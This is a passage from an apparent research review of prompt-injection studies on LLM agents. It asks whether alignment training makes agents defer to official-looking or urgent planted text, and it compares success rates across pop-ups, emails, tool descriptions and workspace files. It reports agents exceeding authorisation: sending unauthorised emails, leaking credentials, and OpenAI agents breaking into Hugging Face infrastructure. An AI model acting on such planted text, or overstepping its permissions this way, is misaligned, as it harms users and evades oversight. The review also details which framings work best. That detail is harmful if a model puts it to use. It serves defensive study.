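Wherever researchers measured a baseline, framed attacks succeeded more often than the baseline, by anywhere from less than 2 percentage points to more than 60. The baseline was never zero, so part of each attack's success came from the plain request or from inserting any text at all.

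Much of the evidence for large effects comes from GPT-4o mini, which was also by far the most easily swayed model in the grading study. The gains were much smaller on the newer models in the second Wharton chat study, and in a comparison of paired emails, a clause claiming authority added only about 4 points. However, the newer studies also used different requests and prompts, so the decline can't be attributed to better models alone.

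The percentages are hard to compare because they measure different things: a tool call with the attacker's target, a click, a broken safety rule, a choice between two harmless instructions, or an answer to a forbidden question. Low baselines also make the gaps hard to compare. Urgency added only 3.4 points in Kim's experiment but nearly doubled the number of violations. None of these studies tested trust and urgency separately in planted text against a neutral instruction of the same length. That comparison would show most directly what each framing adds.

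## Does alignment training cause the deference?

Lu and colleagues argue that alignment training makes agents vulnerable to trust framing, which they call the alignment paradox. The strongest form of the argument is that developers train models to obey system-level instructions over other text, but a model can't check where text comes from, so in practice it learns to obey text that looks system-level. The better it learns this, the more likely it is to obey a good imitation. Training models to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because a request to verify an account or install an update doesn't look harmful. If this is right, the most thoroughly aligned models should be the easiest to persuade with official-looking text, and more training of the same kind would make them more vulnerable.

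Alignment training almost certainly makes models easier to redirect with planted instructions, because it teaches them to follow instructions reliably. A model fresh from pretraining mostly continues whatever text it receives. But this effect would make aligned agents vulnerable to any planted instruction, however plainly worded, whereas the paradox is the narrower claim that alignment training gives extra influence to text that imitates the system.

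Lu and colleagues also mix deference with false prerequisites. To support the paradox, they note that their most potent rules present the pop-up as a mandatory step before the user's task can continue. This tactic can work without any deference to official sources.

### Why the pop-up results are weak evidence

Lu and colleagues infer the paradox from how easily advanced models such as GPT-4V and Qwen3-VL were persuaded. Both needed an average of 1.18 rewrites per success during the search, the fewest of the six agents. But UI-TARS needed only 1.30. In the main test, GPT-4V clicked about two percentage points more often than UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, and less often than Qwen2.5-VL. Lu and colleagues also write in their introduction that models with stronger safety alignment are "often" more susceptible, but in their discussion that they are "sometimes" more vulnerable.

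Even a large difference between these models would be hard to interpret, because they come from different developers and differ in their training data, their age and the way they process images. Lu and colleagues describe GPT-4V as having had extensive alignment training, but they don't measure how much alignment training any of the models had. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL belong to the same family, but a new generation changes far more than alignment training. None of the comparisons shows one model before and after that training.

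The counts of trust and urgency don't fit the paradox well either. UI-TARS, a specialised screen agent, had the highest share of trust (126 of 129, compared with 94 of 127 for GPT-4V). If these counts measured deference to authority, a model built to operate interfaces would be more deferential than GPT-4V, which had extensive alignment training. But the counts probably just reflect how often each agent dismissed a pop-up, so they would be weak support for the paradox even if GPT-4V had the highest share.

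### Three explanations and what they predict

If some agents do respond more to official-looking text than to the same request in plain words, at least three things could cause this.

- **Alignment training.** Models learn from their developers to defer to system-level instructions, and they extend this to anything that looks like one.
- **Pretraining.** Models learn how people respond to officials, experts and bosses from the human writing they train on, before alignment training begins.
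- **Capability.** Better models read more of the screen, understand more of it and can carry out more of what it asks. A weak agent may seem robust because it overlooked the notice or failed to find the button.

To tell these apart, it helps to separate an agent's general readiness to comply from its response to authority. Let $r_M(w)$ be the attack success rate of model $M$ with wording $w$. The extra effect of trust framing is then

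$$\Delta_M = r_M(\text{trust}) - r_M(\text{neutral}).$$

If the paradox holds, $\Delta_M$ should be higher after alignment training than before it in the same model. If training raises both success rates equally, the model has become more compliant in general, and $\Delta_M$ stays the same.

| Explanation | Before alignment training | After alignment training | With greater capability |
|---|---|---|---|
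| Alignment training | Little extra effect of trust framing | Larger extra effect | No clear prediction |
| Pretraining | Extra effect already present | Roughly the same extra effect | No clear prediction |
| Capability | Depends on what the model can do | Changes only if training makes the agent more capable | Both success rates rise |

The explanations can all be partly true. For instance, a model might learn to associate official language with obedience in pretraining, and alignment training might then make it act on that association.

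Several findings described above have been used to support different explanations, but none separates the effects of pretraining from those of alignment training. Geng and colleagues attribute the influence of CEOs, experts and majorities to social patterns that models learn in pretraining. But all six models they tested had also been through alignment training, so the patterns could have come from either stage. In Barkett's experiment, a stated rule about whose judgment took precedence moved a small model far more than credentials did. This looks more like instruction-following than deference to expertise, but Barkett also tested only finished models. Zeng's finding that Llama-3.1-8B represents formal and social rank differently suggests that more than one explanation may be needed. For example, a model could learn to defer to experts in pretraining and to give system messages priority in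 alignment training.

### The paired-email experiment

In May 2026, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian published a comparison closer to what the question requires. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails for an assistant that could send email. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In the authority version, the clause claimed that someone had already approved the action, or cited company policy. In the neutral version, it made an ordinary request, sometimes with a note of urgency or a remark that a reply from the assistant would be acceptable.

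The researchers also varied what the user had authorised. In one condition, the user asked only for a summary or something similar, so the agent should not have sent anything. In the other, the user asked the agent to reply. The system prompt allowed the agent to act when the user had authorised it or when the request matched a company policy it could verify.

The experiment compared Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model trained further to resist prompt injections. That training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more likely. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

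| User authorised | Model | Neutral clause | Authority clause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 4.2 points |
| Reading only | SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 3.1 points |
| Replying | Llama-3.3-70B | 97.3% | 97.7% | 0.4 points |
| Replying | SecAlign-70B | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.1 points |

When the user had authorised only reading, the security-trained model, SecAlign, sent emails far more often than the original model. The rate rose by 35.3 points for neutral emails and 34.2 points for emails claiming authority. The training made the model more likely to exceed its instructions in general, but did not make it especially responsive to claims of authority.

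The slight fall in the difference, from 4.2 to 3.1 points, shouldn't be taken as evidence that SecAlign resists authority better. Once a model sends 85% of the time, the second clause has little room to raise the rate. Odds partly correct for this. The authority clause multiplied the odds of sending by

$$\frac{0.540/0.460}{0.498/0.502} \approx 1.18$$

for Llama and by about 1.31 for SecAlign. On this scale the effect of authority grew a little. If each rate comes from all 4,200 emails, a rough test that treats the emails as independent gives a $p$ of about 0.2 for the change, so it could easily be chance. A test that used the pairing would be more precise, but it would need the results for individual emails.

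The neutral clause may also have hidden part of the effect of authority, because an email that says an automatic reply is fine already gives the agent a reason to send one. The gap might have been larger if the comparison emails had asked for a reply without mentioning the assistant.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer two possible reasons for SecAlign's behavior. It may have learned in training to suppress its response to the typical form of an injection, which these polite emails didn't have. Or it may have been trained on the assumption that an agent should never act on outside content, which conflicts with a system prompt that sometimes allows this. Neither reason has much to do with deference to official-looking text.

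Another of their tests shows that the security training was narrow. They asked both models to summarise emails containing 4,300 human-written injections and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email in response, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. SecAlign avoided acting on overt attacks but had become worse at reporting them. An evaluation that counted only successful attacks would have found no difference between the models.

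This experiment still doesn't test alignment training as a whole, because Llama-3.3-70B had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before the extra training. SecAlign was also meant to reduce obedience to text in tool results, whereas the paradox concerns training that increases obedience to system messages. The experiment shows that one kind of security training can impair an agent's ability to recognize what its user has delegated, but it doesn't support the idea that such training makes agents especially susceptible to authority.

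### Responses to status at different stages of training

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) compares the same models after two successive stages of alignment training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate good responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it then learns which of two responses people or other models prefer. If deference grows as alignment training proceeds, it should be stronger after DPO than after SFT.

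The researchers gave pairs of agents jobs of unequal status, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and had them talk for up to 15 turns. In one experiment, one agent tried to change the other's opinion. In another, it made a request that the other should have refused. GPT-5 judged whether each attempt succeeded. The table shows success rates when the agent making the attempt had the lower or the higher status.

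| Model and stage | Persuasion: lower status | Persuasion: higher status | Unsafe request: lower status | Unsafe request: higher status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 23.3% | 26.7% | 4.6% | 8.2% |
| Mistral 7B after DPO | 22.6% | 26.4% | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| OLMo 32B after SFT | 19.4% | 22.1% | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| OLMo 32B after DPO | 18.9% | 21.8% | 5.9% | 6.5% |

Higher status helped in every row, but DPO hardly changed the size of the advantage. For persuasion, the advantage rose from 3.4 to 3.8 points in Mistral and from 2.7 to 2.9 in OLMo. For unsafe requests, the advantage fell slightly in both models. Vijjini and colleagues found no significant difference between the training stages and concluded that these effects come mainly from pretraining and the context of the conversation.

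The results count against DPO as the source of deference in these two models. They don't show that pretraining is the source, because SFT is also part of alignment training and the researchers didn't test either model before SFT. A model first learns to follow instructions reliably during SFT, so SFT is at least as likely as DPO to teach deference.

The set-up also differs from a planted notice because each agent had a persona that made its own rank clear. An agent playing a teacher may have deferred to the principal because the role called for it. As with the trainee in Barkett's experiment, an outsider could hardly arrange this.

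In the same study, status had less effect on larger models. Its persuasive advantage fell from 6.1 points to 1.6 between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, from 4.7 to 1.8 between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5, and from 4.1 to 3.3 between the 7B and 24B versions of Mistral. If size is a fair guide to capability here, status also had less effect on more capable models.

Instruction-following could also reduce deference. When the prompt told GPT-5 not to show the effect of status, the success rate of higher-status persuaders fell from 18.2% of conversations to 1.8%. The rate for lower-status persuaders fell from 15.7% to 1.6%, so GPT-5 became hard for either group to persuade. The same instruction had a smaller effect on Llama 3.1 8B, where the success rate of higher-status persuaders fell from 26.6% to 20.7%. Obedience to system-level instructions, which is the weakness described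 by the alignment paradox, also gave the developer a way to limit the problem here.

### Models that respond to commands in opposite ways

If alignment training always taught models to defer to commanding language, aligned models should at least all respond to it in the same direction. An, Song and colleagues (2026) tested six aligned models on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* To measure deference, they added a wrong answer that the user supposedly believed and recorded whether the model went along with it.

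The system prompt told the model to put either truth or the user's satisfaction first. The user's message could include any combination of four kinds of pressure: a demand for obedience, an insult, approval that depended on compliance, and an order to disregard outside facts. This gave $2 \times 2^4 = 32$ versions of the prompt. Testing all of them let the researchers estimate the effect of each element separately.

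They fitted a logistic regression in which each element was coded as $-1$ when absent and $+1$ when present, so adding an element with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the odds of deference by $e^{2\beta}$. The table shows their coefficients converted to these multipliers. A value above 1 means the pressure increased deference, and a value below 1 means the pressure reduced it.

| Model | Demand for obedience | Order to disregard outside facts |
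|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 109 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 1.2 (not significant) |

A demand for obedience made GPT-5 and the three smaller Qwen models more likely to accept the wrong answer, but made Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Pro less likely to do so. An and colleagues suggest that these opposite responses reflect differences in alignment and instruction-following. That is plausible, but they didn't compare any model before and after training, so something else could be the cause. GPT-5's odds ratios are also less alarming than they look, because multiplying very small odds by 109 can still leave a modest rate.

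In the study, the user, who has real authority over the model, demanded obedience, and giving in meant accepting a wrong answer. An agent that reads a fake system notice faces a different decision. Still, the study makes it hard to claim that aligned models generally defer more when someone speaks to them with authority. What a model learned, and from which examples, probably matters more than how much alignment training it had.

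### Capability

Results already described partly support the capability explanation. Older agents tended to overlook pop-ups that newer ones noticed, and step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3-32B much more likely to act on a poisoned tool description. If capability were the main cause, though, stronger models should usually fall for more attacks.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 19 models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents worked on 40 realistic computer tasks, such as fixing errors and setting up software, while exposed to text planted to make them leak passwords, damage files or install untrusted programs. In 26,220 runs without added defences, each model's average attack success rate fell between 3.2% and 41.9%.

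Models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were slightly less vulnerable ($r = -0.28$). Differences in these scores accounted for only about 8% of the variation in vulnerability between models, and with 19 models a correlation this weak could easily be chance. A simple version of the capability explanation predicts the opposite, that more capable models are more vulnerable, though this result doesn't establish that they are safer.

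Agents that took more steps on ordinary tasks were more vulnerable ($r$ of about 0.50). But for any one model, tasks that took more steps were no more dangerous than shorter ones ($r$ of about 0). So the number of steps, and the added exposure that comes with it, probably wasn't the cause. Models that take many steps may have some other habit that makes them easier to redirect.

The models in *INFUSE* also differed in their alignment training, which could hide an effect of capability. Developers often give their strongest models more safety training, so a greater tendency to resist an attack might offset the extra ability to carry it out. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare trust framing with neutral wording, so their results concern vulnerability to planted text in general.

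### Training on conflicting instructions

The alignment paradox predicts that if learning to obey system messages makes a model easier to fool with imitations of them, training it to obey them more strictly should make it even easier to fool. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini this kind of training and found that it became harder to fool.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each task had a high-ranked instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and revised them in response to its answers. A short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the rule. To stop GPT-5-Mini from refusing everything, the researchers included harmless requests that looked forbidden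 and counted a refusal as a failure.

One attack held out of training inserted a fake system message that gave the attacker authority, which is about as literal as a trust framing can be in text. The trained model resisted this attack better than the original model did, and it also improved on most other tests.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
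| CyberSecEval 2 (conflicts and injections) | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |

The attacks in the internal injection test were fixed in advance, so a perfect score doesn't rule out new attacks that would succeed. The researchers therefore paid 127 people to attack the models, let them refine their attempts and offered a bonus for success. Training reduced the share of tasks on which an attacker succeeded from 36.2% to 11.7%, even though attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the untrained one. When the researchers trained another model specifically to attack the trained one, the attacking model's success rate rose steadily.

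The training made the model's chat answers slightly less appealing. Graders preferred them to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a score for how much users would like the responses fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Removing the harmless requests that looked forbidden from the training examples raised the average resistance score slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but lowered helpfulness on safety-related conversations from 0.773 to 0.613.

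Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, improved resistance to attacks with examples that contained no realistic attacks. They built 9,544 small puzzles in which the system message and the user's message each asked the model to transform the other. For example, the system message might ask the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user asked for the system message with its upper and lower case swapped. The correct response was to put the user's message inside the tags without following the instruction in it.

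The researchers measured how well each model did its higher-ranked task when another message conflicted with it, as a fraction of how well it did without the conflict:

$$\text{conflict resistance} = \frac{A^{\text{conflict}}}{A^{\text{reference}}}.$$

Training on the puzzles raised average resistance by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. The tests covered rules, safety, competing tasks and instructions planted in tool results. In one case, the original Qwen model followed an instruction in a software project's file and tried to run an installer, while the trained version summarised the project and asked the user first. Average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. Chen and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to the trained models.

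Both studies suggest that a model can learn to obey system messages more strictly while getting better at ignoring text that lacks their authority. The paradox rests on the assumption that these two goals conflict, which treats deference as a response to how text looks. Training on conflicting messages rewards a model for attending to a message's actual role, so a convincing style is no longer enough to make the model obey.

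A real incident also fits poorly with the idea that agents are too obedient to system messages. Chen and colleagues describe an evaluation during which OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had taken messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages, so stricter obedience to those system messages would have helped.

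However, nearly all the tests in these studies involve an open conflict between a higher-ranked instruction and a lower-ranked message. A false prerequisite seldom creates such a conflict. SecAlign never sent an email in response to thousands of overt injections, yet it sent most of the replies that its user hadn't authorised. The paired emails would be a good way to test whether the models trained on conflicts have the same problem.

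### The comparison that would decide it

A decisive experiment would train two copies of one pretrained model on the same tool-use and instruction-following tasks, but teach only one copy to rank system messages above other text. Researchers would then give both copies the same planted requests, with trust framing and with neutral wording of equal length. The paradox predicts a larger gap in compliance between the wordings in the copy that learned the ranking. If the gap is smaller in that copy, this kind of training protects against trust framing. If the gap is the same in both copies, the ranking isn't the cause.

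The researchers would also need to test the model before any alignment training, to see whether pretraining alone produces a gap. This is difficult because a pretrained model may not produce usable tool calls, but they could show it worked examples in the prompt or ask it to choose between two actions. Repeating the experiment with several sizes of model would test the capability explanation. Researchers should also record whether each agent noticed the planted text, so that they don't mistake an oversight for resistance.

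The quantity of interest is the difference between two gaps:

$$D = \left[r_{\text{ranked}}(\text{trust}) - r_{\text{ranked}}(\text{neutral})\right] - \left[r_{\text{unranked}}(\text{trust}) - r_{\text{unranked}}(\text{neutral})\right].$$

Measuring $D$ takes a large sample because chance affects all four success rates. With $n$ independent trials for each rate, the standard error of $D$ is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points at the usual significance threshold, the standard error must be about 3.6 points. That takes up to 784 trials per rate, or about 3,100 in total. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take up to four times as many.

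OLMo would be a practical model to start with because its developers publish it before alignment training and after each stage. Vijjini and colleagues have already tested the 32B version at two of those stages. That version accepts only text, so testing it could settle the question for emails and tool descriptions, but testing pop-ups would require a model that also accepts screenshots.

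## Where the framings fail

Attacks that use official or urgent wording often fail. Even the refined pop-ups worked on GPT-4V in fewer than a fifth of Gmail trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 never called a tool whose description included a long text about compliance. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of personal assistant agents, gives the fullest record of such failures, describing both failed and successful attacks.

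The agents worked in simulated offices with 50 to 60 files, an inbox and access to web pages. Each of the 120 scenarios was a 64-turn conversation in one of five fields: software, finance, healthcare administration, law, or running servers. The attacker could plant text in a workspace instruction file, which the agent reads as an operating procedure, in an email that seemed to come from a colleague, or in a web page. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action. The researchers ran five models on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and ran one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two other frameworks, for 2,520 trials in total. The table shows the attack success rates on OpenClaw.

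| Model | Web pages | Email | Workspace files | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% |

Wei and colleagues report average success rates of 69.4% for workspace files, 60.5% for email and 38.4% for web pages. These averages count Claude three times, once for each framework. Counting each model once gives 75.5%, 60.5% and 43.0%.

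The researchers conclude, plausibly, that agents are more careful with less trusted channels. But they wrote different attacks for each channel, so the differences in success rates partly reflect how good those attacks were. The ranking of channels by success rate also varied. On a framework called Nanobot, Claude fell for 62.5% of the email attacks and 50.0% of those in workspace files. The percentages for the two extra frameworks can't all come from 40 scenarios per channel but fit 24, so those comparisons probably used fewer scenarios.

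Many of the most informative failures happened while the researchers were still designing the attacks, mostly against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers describe these failures without giving success rates, so these accounts are closer to case notes than to measurements.

### Claims that the agent could check

The first attempts used web dashboards that displayed false figures, such as a wrong account number. There were twelve versions, with increasingly professional designs and plausible explanations for the changed figures, and none worked on any model. Better design didn't help because the agents compared the dashboard's figures with their own files, which had different values, and relied on the files.

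The agent ran a similar check on an email that seemed to come from the team's treasurer and asked for a change to payment details. It compared the email with five local sources, found that they agreed with one another but not with the email, and flagged the email as likely fraud. In the threshold model described earlier, the conflicting records lowered $q$, the chance that the message was genuine, too far for the treasurer's authority to make up for it.

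The attack worked once the researchers planted the false account number in five places, including meeting notes and an audit record. This gave the attacker much more access than the single channel the study's threat model allows. The failed version is more realistic for an outsider who can only send email.

### Minor alerts and too many alerts

Web pages were more successful when they left the agent's figures alone and claimed that using them would be dangerous. One page falsely reported that a payment account was under review for sanctions and offered a replacement. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to the attacker's account, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted however serious the alert was.

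Agents ignored less serious warnings, such as suggestions of a better payment route and moderate risk scores. When every dashboard showed an alert at once, they became suspicious and rejected all the alerts. The threshold model could explain both results. A minor warning gives an agent little to gain by acting (a low $B$), and several simultaneous emergencies are hard to believe (a low $q$). Exaggerating the danger can therefore make an urgency framing less effective. However, the study doesn't report how many times each kind of alert was tried, so we can't tell from the results how serious a warning must be to work.

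Urgency may also be more convincing where emergencies are normal. Attacks succeeded most often in the server scenarios and least often in the legal ones. The researchers suggest this is because server operators routinely share technical details quickly during outages, while lawyers' duty of confidentiality gives an agent a reason to hold back.

### Who is asking

Requests from high-ranking senders could still fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed confidential settings after an email from the treasurer that was presented as a routine cross-check of a payment. After an email from the chief financial officer, who outranks the treasurer, Claude either asked what was needed or left out the sensitive items. Wei and colleagues infer that Claude judged whether the request fitted the sender's job, and a treasurer would plausibly check payment details.

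The chief financial officer's email also made a broader and vaguer request than the other one. The researchers found elsewhere that precise instructions worked better than vague ones, whoever sent them, so comparing these two emails can't show whether the sender's job or the precision of the request made the difference. The result does fit the earlier finding that an impressive title adds little by itself.

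Familiar names had a larger effect. In each of eight server scenarios, the researchers hid five decoy secrets in the workspace and counted how many appeared in Claude's output. Claude leaked all 40 when the workspace gave colleagues' names, but only 19 when the researchers replaced the names with role titles such as "the incident commander" and kept the planted text the same. They think Claude could no longer match the sender of a message to someone named in the workspace. Claude still leaked nearly half of the secrets, though, and a company could hardly remove every name from its files.

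Attacks also succeeded more often in longer conversations. In a sample of eight finance scenarios, attacks on Claude succeeded 50.0% of the time in 10-turn conversations and 77.5% of the time in 64-turn ones. For GPT-5.1, the rate rose from 75.0% to 95.0%. The researchers suggest that an agent that has spent longer learning how a team works is more willing to follow instructions that seem to come from that team.

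### Actions that Claude never took

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials to an unauthorised address or carried out a destructive action, such as deleting production files, even when the planted text cited a compliance rule. GPT-5.1 took these actions in 60% to 63% of cases.

However, the benchmark has only 15 scenarios of each kind. A model with a 10% failure rate would still pass all 15 about a fifth of the time ($0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$). The result is good evidence that Claude is much safer than GPT-5.1 here, but weak evidence for a strict upper limit on Claude's failure rate.

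Whether Claude refused also depended on how recognisable the harmful action was. In 65% of the scenarios about leaking data, it put protected information, sometimes including credentials, into a report or draft email that someone else might send, although it refused to send a password to a stranger. When a harmful script replaced a familiar one, Claude ran it without rereading it, but it inspected and refused to run a similar script in a new file.

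### Commands and statements

Wei and colleagues argue that Claude's defences depend on whether planted text gives a command or states a fact. Their evidence is a comparison of three false alerts on compliance dashboards in the server scenarios. The dashboards had the same visual style and targeted the same kind of data.

| What the alert did | How Claude responded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to update a database | Checked four sources and left the database alone | Safe |
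| Told the agent to update an incident log | Called the alert a prompt injection, but repeated the attacker's value in its warning | Partly compromised |
| Stated that an identifier did not match the live system | Reported the false mismatch to a vice-president as a serious problem | Compromised |

The explanation is reasonable because an unexpected command gives the agent a reason to question who sent it. A statement only gives the agent something to report, and reporting discrepancies is part of its job during an outage.

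But three cases prove very little, because if one of the three alerts was going to succeed for some unrelated reason, it would be the one phrased as a statement a third of the time. The alerts also made different claims, and in the first case another part of the same page contradicted the alert, which made it easier to catch. The dashboards also count against the theory, because a false account number is a statement of fact too, and all twelve versions failed. It may matter more whether the agent has anything to check the claim against. To test this, researchers would have to phrase each of many claims both ways and vary whether the agent's own files contradict them.

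An agent that refuses a command isn't necessarily safe, because it may still believe the claims that came with it. Cuvin and colleagues saw this when they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy the best air fryer on a website. A pop-up urged it to buy one model before it sold out. With a small reasoning budget, the agent dismissed the pop-up as marketing and later chose a different model. With a much larger budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled the message as a possible sign of quality and bought the advertised model. A measure based on clicks on the pop-up would count both runs as resistance.

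### Agents that never met the text

An attack can also fail because the agent never reads it. The attack success rate is the product of two probabilities:

$$\text{attack success rate} = P(\text{agent meets the text}) \times P(\text{agent obeys} \mid \text{agent meets the text}).$$

An agent may fail to obey planted text because it never encountered the text or because it encountered the text and resisted it. Rashidi separated the two by counting tool calls. When the planted text was in the output of the second tool, a trial counted as a non-encounter if the agent stopped after one call, and as resistance if the agent made at least two calls and didn't obey. The table applies this method to the authority wording.

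| Model | Position of the text | Trials that met it | Trials that obeyed | Share of encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | First tool | 18 of 20 | 12 | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | Second tool | 7 of 20 | 4 | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | Third tool | 7 of 20 | 2 | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | First tool | 11 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

Once it encountered the text, GPT-4o mini was nearly as easy to persuade at the second tool (57%) as at the first (67%). Its overall rate fell much more steeply, mostly because it encountered the text less often at the second tool.

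Claude Haiku's 0% combines both kinds of failure. It called no tools in nine trials with the attack, but it also called none in 9 of 20 trials without it, which suggests that the attack didn't cause the inaction. The nine attacked trials included all four data-deletion tasks, in which Haiku declined to delete anything, said that it lacked permission or recommended manual steps. Its caution about the user's request happened to protect it from the attacker's.

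The other 11 trials, which include all four tasks about access rights, are better evidence of resistance. Even if only these count, the difference from GPT-4o mini's 12 of 18 is hard to attribute to chance ($p$ of about 0.0004). But they don't show that Haiku is immune, because a model that obeyed in 20% of encounters would have about a 9% chance of resisting 11 times in a row. The true number of encounters may also be lower than 11, because Rashidi counted tool calls without checking that the agent had called the tool that carried the text.

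An agent that seldom calls tools is also less useful. If Haiku's developers later made it call tools more often, it would encounter more planted text, and the nine cases in which it encountered none don't show how it would respond.

### Urgency as a warning sign

People have learned to distrust some urgent messages. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of phishing emails written by language models, readers explained what made an email seem credible or suspicious. In 52.4% of the comments that judged urgency or pressure, readers said it made the email more credible, and in the other 47.6% they said it made the email less credible. Some readers thought a deadline made an email more realistic, while others wondered why the sender was pushing them.

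Language models may have learned something similar. Tan and colleagues refined phishing emails against six email agents, then examined 180 responses to those emails. They calculated the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between each principle of persuasion and failure to detect the phishing. Agents were somewhat less likely to miss a phishing email that used urgency (−0.20) or authority (−0.15), and more likely to miss one that presented its request as part of work already under way (+0.24).

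These correlations are weak, and differences between the agents could explain them. Each agent received emails refined specifically against it. If the emails for the most resistant agents used more urgency, urgency would seem to help detection even if it had no effect.

The researchers therefore also changed the framing directly. They wrote one set of instructions for generating phishing emails that relied partly on appearing to continue existing work, then removed this element or replaced it with authority and urgency. The agent counted as detecting an email if it reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed.

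| Framing of the emails | GPT-5.4: detected | GPT-5.4: complied | Gemini 3.5 Flash: detected | Gemini 3.5 Flash: complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing existing work | 25% | 17% | 67% | 8% |
| That framing removed | 58% | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Authority and urgency instead | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Adding authority and urgency raised GPT-5.4's detection rate well above what removing the original framing did. This is the most direct evidence that these cues can warn a model. However, the percentages suggest only about 12 phishing emails per version, so Gemini's improvement could easily be chance, and the drop in GPT-5.4's compliance amounts to about two emails. The experiment also combined authority with urgency, so it can't show which of them raised detection.

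Urgency can still help an attacker who ties it to something true. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun et al., 2026) studied an attacker who could read an earlier, harmless conversation between the user and the agent. The attacker then planted a single message that used a real detail from it, such as a failed task, as a reason to act quickly. On the AgentDojo tasks, this raised the overall attack success rate by 14.9 points compared with a low-pressure message that used nothing from the conversation. Using the detail to make the request sound important but not urgent lowered the rate by 1.4 points.

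Against one model, Qwen3.6-35B, the urgent message succeeded in 84.0% of cases when it used an event from the task and 42.4% when it used a random detail. The low-pressure message succeeded in 16.8%, but comparing it with the urgent message doesn't isolate the effect of urgency, because the urgent message also had the real detail. Most attackers also can't read a user's earlier conversations to find such details.

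The two studies' results would be consistent if models resist unexplained urgency but accept urgency that follows from information they already have. The studies also tested different models, since Han and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash might have resisted the urgent messages too.

### More capable models

Manipulative web designs, often called "dark patterns", also test whether better models detect false claims. Cuvin and colleagues found that the designs worked on agents in 60% to 79% of the tasks on generated websites, compared with 31% for people. They then varied the size of one model and the reasoning budget of another.

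| Model | Setting | Manipulation succeeded | User's task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion parameters | 38.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 billion parameters | 73.7% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 256 reasoning tokens | 37.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16,384 reasoning tokens | 71.2% | 26.9% |

The researchers conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but the weaker agents often failed at both the manipulation and the task. For the smallest Qwen model, the success rates for the two add up to only about 50%, so at least half of its runs achieved neither. With Gemini's smallest reasoning budget, at least 46% of runs achieved neither. Many of these runs may be like Haiku's non-encounters, in which a weak agent was safe because it never reached the point where the design could mislead it. The air fryer example suggests that extra reasoning can also do real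 harm. OpenAI's o3 was neither more vulnerable nor safer with more reasoning.

Agents fared better in *SusBench*, which inserted manipulative designs into 55 real websites. They avoided the designs in 62% to 68% of cases, about as often as the 29 human participants (67.5%). The agents did particularly well against false prerequisites, such as a message suggesting that the user had to download an app to continue. GPT-5 avoided these in 91.4% of cases, whereas in the study by Cuvin and colleagues they worked on the same model in 65.0% of cases.

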